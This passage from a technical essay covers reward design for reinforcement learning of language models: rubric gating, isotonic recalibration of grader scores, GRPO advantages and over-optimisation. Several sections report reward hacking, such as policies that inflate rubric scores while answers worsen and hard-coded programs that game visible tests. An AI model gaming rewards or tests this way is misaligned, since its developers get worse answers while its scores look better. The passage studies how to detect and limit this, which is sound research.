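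Another monotone table would have led to the right choice. If A ranks first for both agents, the best fit keeps the 8 and gives the other eight cells −6. This table has a total squared error of 288, lower than the 320 of the table that QMIX learned, but training didn't reach it.

In 2020, Rashid and colleagues responded with Weighted QMIX, which reduces the weight of errors on less promising combinations. One version gives full weight to combinations whose current estimate is too low. The other gives full weight mainly to the combination with the highest value under a second network that has no monotonicity constraint. If every cell except the 8 has a weight of 0.1, the weighted average for A rises to 4.7 while B and C stay at −4, so both agents choose A. The other eight estimates are still wrong, but the agents only need to know which combination is best.

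### Detail that helps only correct answers

Rubrics can have the same problem. Suppose detail makes a correct answer better but does nothing for a wrong one:

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 6 | 10 |

This table is monotone, so a lattice can fit it exactly, but a weighted sum can't. The closest weighted sum scores the wrong answers −1 and 1 and the correct ones 7 and 9, so adding detail to a wrong answer raises its score by two points.

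If detail makes a wrong answer more convincing, and so more harmful, a brief wrong answer might deserve a score of 3 and a detailed one 0. No function that is monotone in both correctness and detail can fit this, because detail should raise the score of a correct answer but lower the score of a wrong one. The closest monotone fit gives both wrong answers 1.5.

One remedy is a gate like the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. This is monotone as long as the rubric total can't be negative. If penalties can push the total below zero, failing an essential criterion could raise a negative reward to zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives credit only when an answer meets the whole group, so early progress earns little. For example, if an answer has an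 independent 50% chance of meeting each of three criteria, guaranteeing that it meets one raises the chance of credit only from 12.5% to 25%.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a softer gate called GEAR. A language model first works out which rubric items depend on others. If the judge gives an item probability p and its prerequisite has probability q, the item counts as

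p × (q + (1 − q)λ),

where λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the item applies at all. With correctness as a strong prerequisite, a 0.9 for detail counts as 0.83 if correctness is 0.9, but only 0.25 if correctness is 0.1.

The researchers trained two models with each kind of reward and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks.

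| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate probably did worse than the weighted sum because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes credit for everything that depends on it. Writing the conditions into the rubric items and keeping the weighted sum raised the two models' average from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Connecting items at random did slightly worse on the medical tasks than not connecting them, so the gain requires the right dependencies.

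Lv and colleagues call their model monotone because a rise in a prerequisite never makes a dependent item less likely, but the total reward can still fall. Suppose giving medical advice earns 1 point, and giving it without mentioning uncertainty loses 2. If the judge assigns a 90% probability that the answer doesn't mention uncertainty, adding advice changes the total by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 before normalisation. The drop is intended, since overconfident medical advice can be worse than none. Forcing the total to rise with every positive item would remove this penalty.

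## Training a policy on a corrected reward

Lower error in the scores doesn't always make a better training signal, because training ignores some errors and is sensitive to others. GRPO, the training method behind several of the earlier results, turns the rewards in each group of answers into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Each update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The advantages don't change if a judge subtracts the same amount from the score of every answer to a prompt, or stretches all the gaps between those scores by the same factor. Isotonic regression can't correct either bias, but neither needs correcting here because only errors in the answers' relative positions affect the advantages.

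A correct chain reduces those errors. The projection inequality implies that isotonic regression on a correct chain never lowers the correlation between the scores and the true values. The correlation is undefined if the fit gives every answer the same score, but this happens only if the original correlation was zero or negative.

### What depends only on order

Choosing the best of n answers depends only on their ranking. If the known order already ranks all n answers, the scores aren't needed to choose the best one.

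Sun and colleagues treat correct ranking as the general goal of reward modelling. Of any two answers, even to different prompts, the one with the higher true reward should also get the higher learned reward. They argue that this is enough for selecting among samples and for contextual bandits, where a policy sees a situation, picks one action and receives its reward. This is because the best policy always picks the top-ranked action when nothing restricts its choice.

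The order of the rewards does not fully determine the best policy when training also penalises moving away from the reference policy π₀. The best policy's probabilities are then proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under π₀, and β is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73%. Doubling both rewards keeps the order the same but raises that probability to 88%.

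The size of the gaps also affects how fast the policy trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the rewards across the policy's own answers. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, even if the ranking is perfect.

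This was tested on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. One training reward kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the gaps between scores.

| Training reward | Variance | Pairs of the policy's answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| Five learned reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |

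Policies trained on the compressed reward improved on the true reward much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned model even worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage may not last, because the true reward levels off sooner when training on a learned model and can start to fall.

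### Replacing rewards with percentiles

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes the dependence on scale by replacing each reward with the probability that the answer beats a new answer from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. The paper calls this percentile a calibrated reward, although it doesn't come from a calibration map. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the original reward doesn't change the percentile. If the six programs were the reference sample, F's percentile would be 0.92 whether the grader gave it 9 or 90.

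Pooling changes percentiles because it creates ties. B falls from 0.58 to 0.42 and D rises from 0.25 to 0.42. Percentiles also discard how much better one answer is than another, so an answer slightly better than everything in the reference sample gets the same percentile as one that is far better. Any mistakes in the ranking carry over to the percentiles, and estimating them from a finite sample adds noise. With the 100 reference answers per prompt that Balashankar and colleagues used, their bound guarantees only that the error stays below 0.14 with 95% probability.

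The percentile u is the right reward for maximising the chance that a single answer from the trained policy beats one from the reference policy, subject to the usual penalty. If the system will generate several answers and keep one, u is no longer the best reward. For best-of-four selection, e^(10u) came close to the best possible transformation because it emphasises the highest percentiles. Exponential transformations raised best-of-four win rates by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summaries over the best competing method. All these transformations rank answers identically, so the ranking alone isn't enough to choose which reward to train on.

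### Ties among the six programs

The table shows the advantages of the six programs before and after isotonic regression, and the advantages they would get from their true values.

| Rewards | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's scores | −1.26 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.84 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| Isotonic regression | −1.30 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| True values, D worth 5 | −1.56 | −0.71 | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
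| True values, D worth 1 | −1.11 | −0.37 | 0 | −1.11 | 1.11 | 1.48 |

B's advantage falls from 0 to −0.43 and D's rises from −0.84 to −0.43, so training now discourages both equally. A, E and F keep their scores, but their advantages move slightly away from zero because pooling reduces the standard deviation from 2.38 to 2.31.

If D is honest, the correction raises the correlation with the true values from 0.86 to 0.95. D's advantage is still negative when it should be slightly positive, because pooling can raise D's score no higher than B's. If D is hard-coded, the correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.93, and training on the corrected scores discourages the cheating program less than training on the raw scores would.

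Isotonic regression leaves the group's average reward unchanged, so for any policy the expected average reward and its exact gradient are the same with or without the correction. The correction affects training only because GRPO treats each corrected score as that answer's own reward, without accounting for its dependence on the other answers in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point about win rates within a group, which always add up to the same total. GRPO still updates the policy on them even though they can't change the expected reward.

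Training aims to raise the true value of the policy's answers, so it makes sense to use the corrected scores, which estimate that value better. But the average reward during training can't show whether the correction helps, so developers need a separate measure of quality.

### Groups that become a single block

If the scores run against the known order strongly enough, isotonic regression gives every answer the same reward. For example, if four programs, listed from fewest tests passed to most, score 7, 5, 6 and 4, each gets a reward of 5.5. Every advantage is then zero, so the group contributes no gradient.

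When isotonic regression pools a whole group of answers, their rewards become equal and their advantages become zero, which is right if the differences were noise. Without pooling, dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences into full-sized advantages. For example, if three answers score 5.00 and three score 5.01, their advantages are −1 and 1. *RC-GRPO* (2026) warns that nearly identical rewards can produce noisy advantages. Pooling only partly prevents this. When n answers are equally good, the chance that isotonic regression puts them all in one block is 1/n, or 17% for six answers. Otherwise, some differences remain, and the division enlarges them.

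Pooling discards useful information if the programs really differ. In the group of four, the last program passed the most tests, and the order was used because the tests are more reliable than the grader. But tied rewards don't train the policy to favor programs like the last one over the other three. Requiring a margin between successive programs or adding the pass rate to the reward would restore the difference. Rearrangement would give the programs 4, 5, 6 and 7, which is reasonable if the grader's spread of scores is about right.

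Verifiers that give only 0 or 1 often produce tied groups, in which all the rewards are identical. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that 28% to 45% of groups were tied. A high rate early in training predicted low final accuracy.

One remedy for a tied group, where every answer has the same reward, is to add invented rewards when calculating the mean and standard deviation. If six correct answers all have a reward of 1, one invented reward of 0.5 gives each of them an advantage of 0.41. If all six are wrong, an invented reward of 0.1 gives each an advantage of −0.41. This reduced the rate of tied groups to between 11% and 18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, but it introduced some bias into the updates.

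The method would work poorly on groups that isotonic regression has tied. It treats any tied reward above zero as a success, so it would reinforce all four programs with a pooled score of 5.5 out of 10, even if they are mediocre. It also gives tied answers the same advantage, so it can't favour the best of them.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews other remedies. DAPO discards tied groups and generates new ones, which takes extra computing time. MT-GRPO trains more on tasks where ties are slowing progress, and RL-ZVP calculates advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each word or word fragment. None of these methods identifies why the rewards tied. Before using one on pooled scores, developers should check whether the grader or the order was wrong.

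### When the reward rises and quality falls

All these calculations treat the policy's answers as fixed, but training changes them. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well and still give high scores to some bad answers that the original policy almost never writes. Training makes those answers more common. Over-optimisation occurs when the training reward (the proxy) keeps rising while true quality falls.

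*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the standard early result, a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models learned to imitate it. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score at first rose roughly with √K, then fell beyond some distance. Here K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed.

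Later experiments show the same pattern with newer kinds of reward:

- In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, at about step 240. By step 600 the proxy had risen to 72%, but the gold score was below its peak. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.
- In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the reward came from a language model that reasons before judging. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by that model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper cautions that this does not prove a decline in quality as people would judge it.
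- In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three frontier models compared a trained policy's medical answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

The last result matters especially for monotone rewards, because the verifier was strong and applied the rubric well. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance. Training on a reward that correctly rises with every rubric item can therefore still lead to worse answers.

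Over-optimisation doesn't happen in every run. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw severe collapses with Gemma and Llama models but none with Qwen3-4B-Base.

Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a policy can improve. In their model, the true rewards have standard deviation σ, the data contain M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

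σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit, but it increases the risk of over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 40%.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score when the labels were exact. A formula using log M instead of √(log M) fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted the original policy's answers rather than training a new policy, so the experiments don't show how well the law describes training.

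Reprocessing the same comparisons, for example with isotonic regression, can bring a policy closer to the limit but can't raise the limit. Raising it requires new information, such as an order known from another source.

### Why recalibration cannot repair the ranking

Suppose an honest answer is worth 7 and scores 7, while a gamed answer is worth 2 and scores 9. Any non-decreasing function of the score gives the gamed answer at least as high a reward as the honest one.

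Fresh labels don't remove this limit. Suppose training raises the gamed share of answers scoring 9 to 90%, where gamed answers are worth 2 and the rest are worth 9. Answers scoring 9 are then worth 2.7 on average, while answers scoring 7 are worth 7. An isotonic map refitted to equal numbers of each would pool both scores at 4.85. The policy would no longer gain from gaming, but the reward wouldn't favour honest answers either, so only the penalty for leaving the reference policy would pull the policy back.

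*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where a reward model can't reliably distinguish excellent answers from great ones. Isotonic regression helps little there because its own errors are larger at the top of a chain.

A recalibration can still limit the damage by reducing how much the policy gains from raising an already high score. Fu and colleagues used the reward σ(r − r_ref), where r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference policy. Raising an answer's lead over the reference from 1 to 2 adds 0.15 to this reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Fu and colleagues compared this reward with other transformations by training policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. The table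 shows how often the trained policy beat the starting model, adjusted for length.

| Reward | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Limited to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

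None of these transformations reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt at any given moment, yet the results range from total failure to a clear improvement. The sigmoid helped mainly by keeping the policy good for longer, and had little effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. It helped less with GRPO, which Fu and colleagues attribute to GRPO having no critic to destabilise. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge the small differences between very high scores that the sigmoid had shrunk.

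An ordering obtained independently of the reward model can correct the model's ranking. If hidden tests show that the honest answer is at least as good as the gamed one, isotonic regression moves both scores to 8. Requiring a margin of 1 moves the honest answer to 8.5 and the gamed one to 7.5, so the policy earns more reward for the honest answer. HERO outperformed training on a reward model alone, which is consistent with this, though its verifier also supplied a reward.

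The order must cover the new answers the policy produces during training, so a ranking collected beforehand isn't enough. The order's mistakes must also differ from the grader's. In the medical experiment, an order derived from the same rubric would have repeated the rubric's omissions, but comparisons made without the rubric might have exposed them. If the policy can learn to game the source of the order, as it can with visible tests, the correction will preserve high rewards for the gamed answers.

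### Labelling the current policy's answers

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Unlike a calibration map, a retrained reward model can learn to rank gamed answers lower. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and trained a policy on it. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels.

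In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it used up to four times as much data. Training on only the latest labels, which kept the amount of data constant, also gave much better results than the first round, so labelling the current policy's answers helps even without more data.

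A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark can be a poor guide to how well it will train a particular policy. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on comparisons of other models' answers. It ranked such answers correctly 76% of the time, but the policy's own answers only 59% of the time. A reward model trained only on comparisons of the policy's answers was correct 63% of the time on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's own. Its rewards also had twice the variance, which speeds up policy training.

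New labels did not reliably fix a policy that had already over-optimised the reward. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Averaging its parameters with those of earlier versions improved the mean result but failed in the worst runs. The most reliable approach was to keep all the labels and restart each round from the original policy, although this discards whatever the previous policy had learned.
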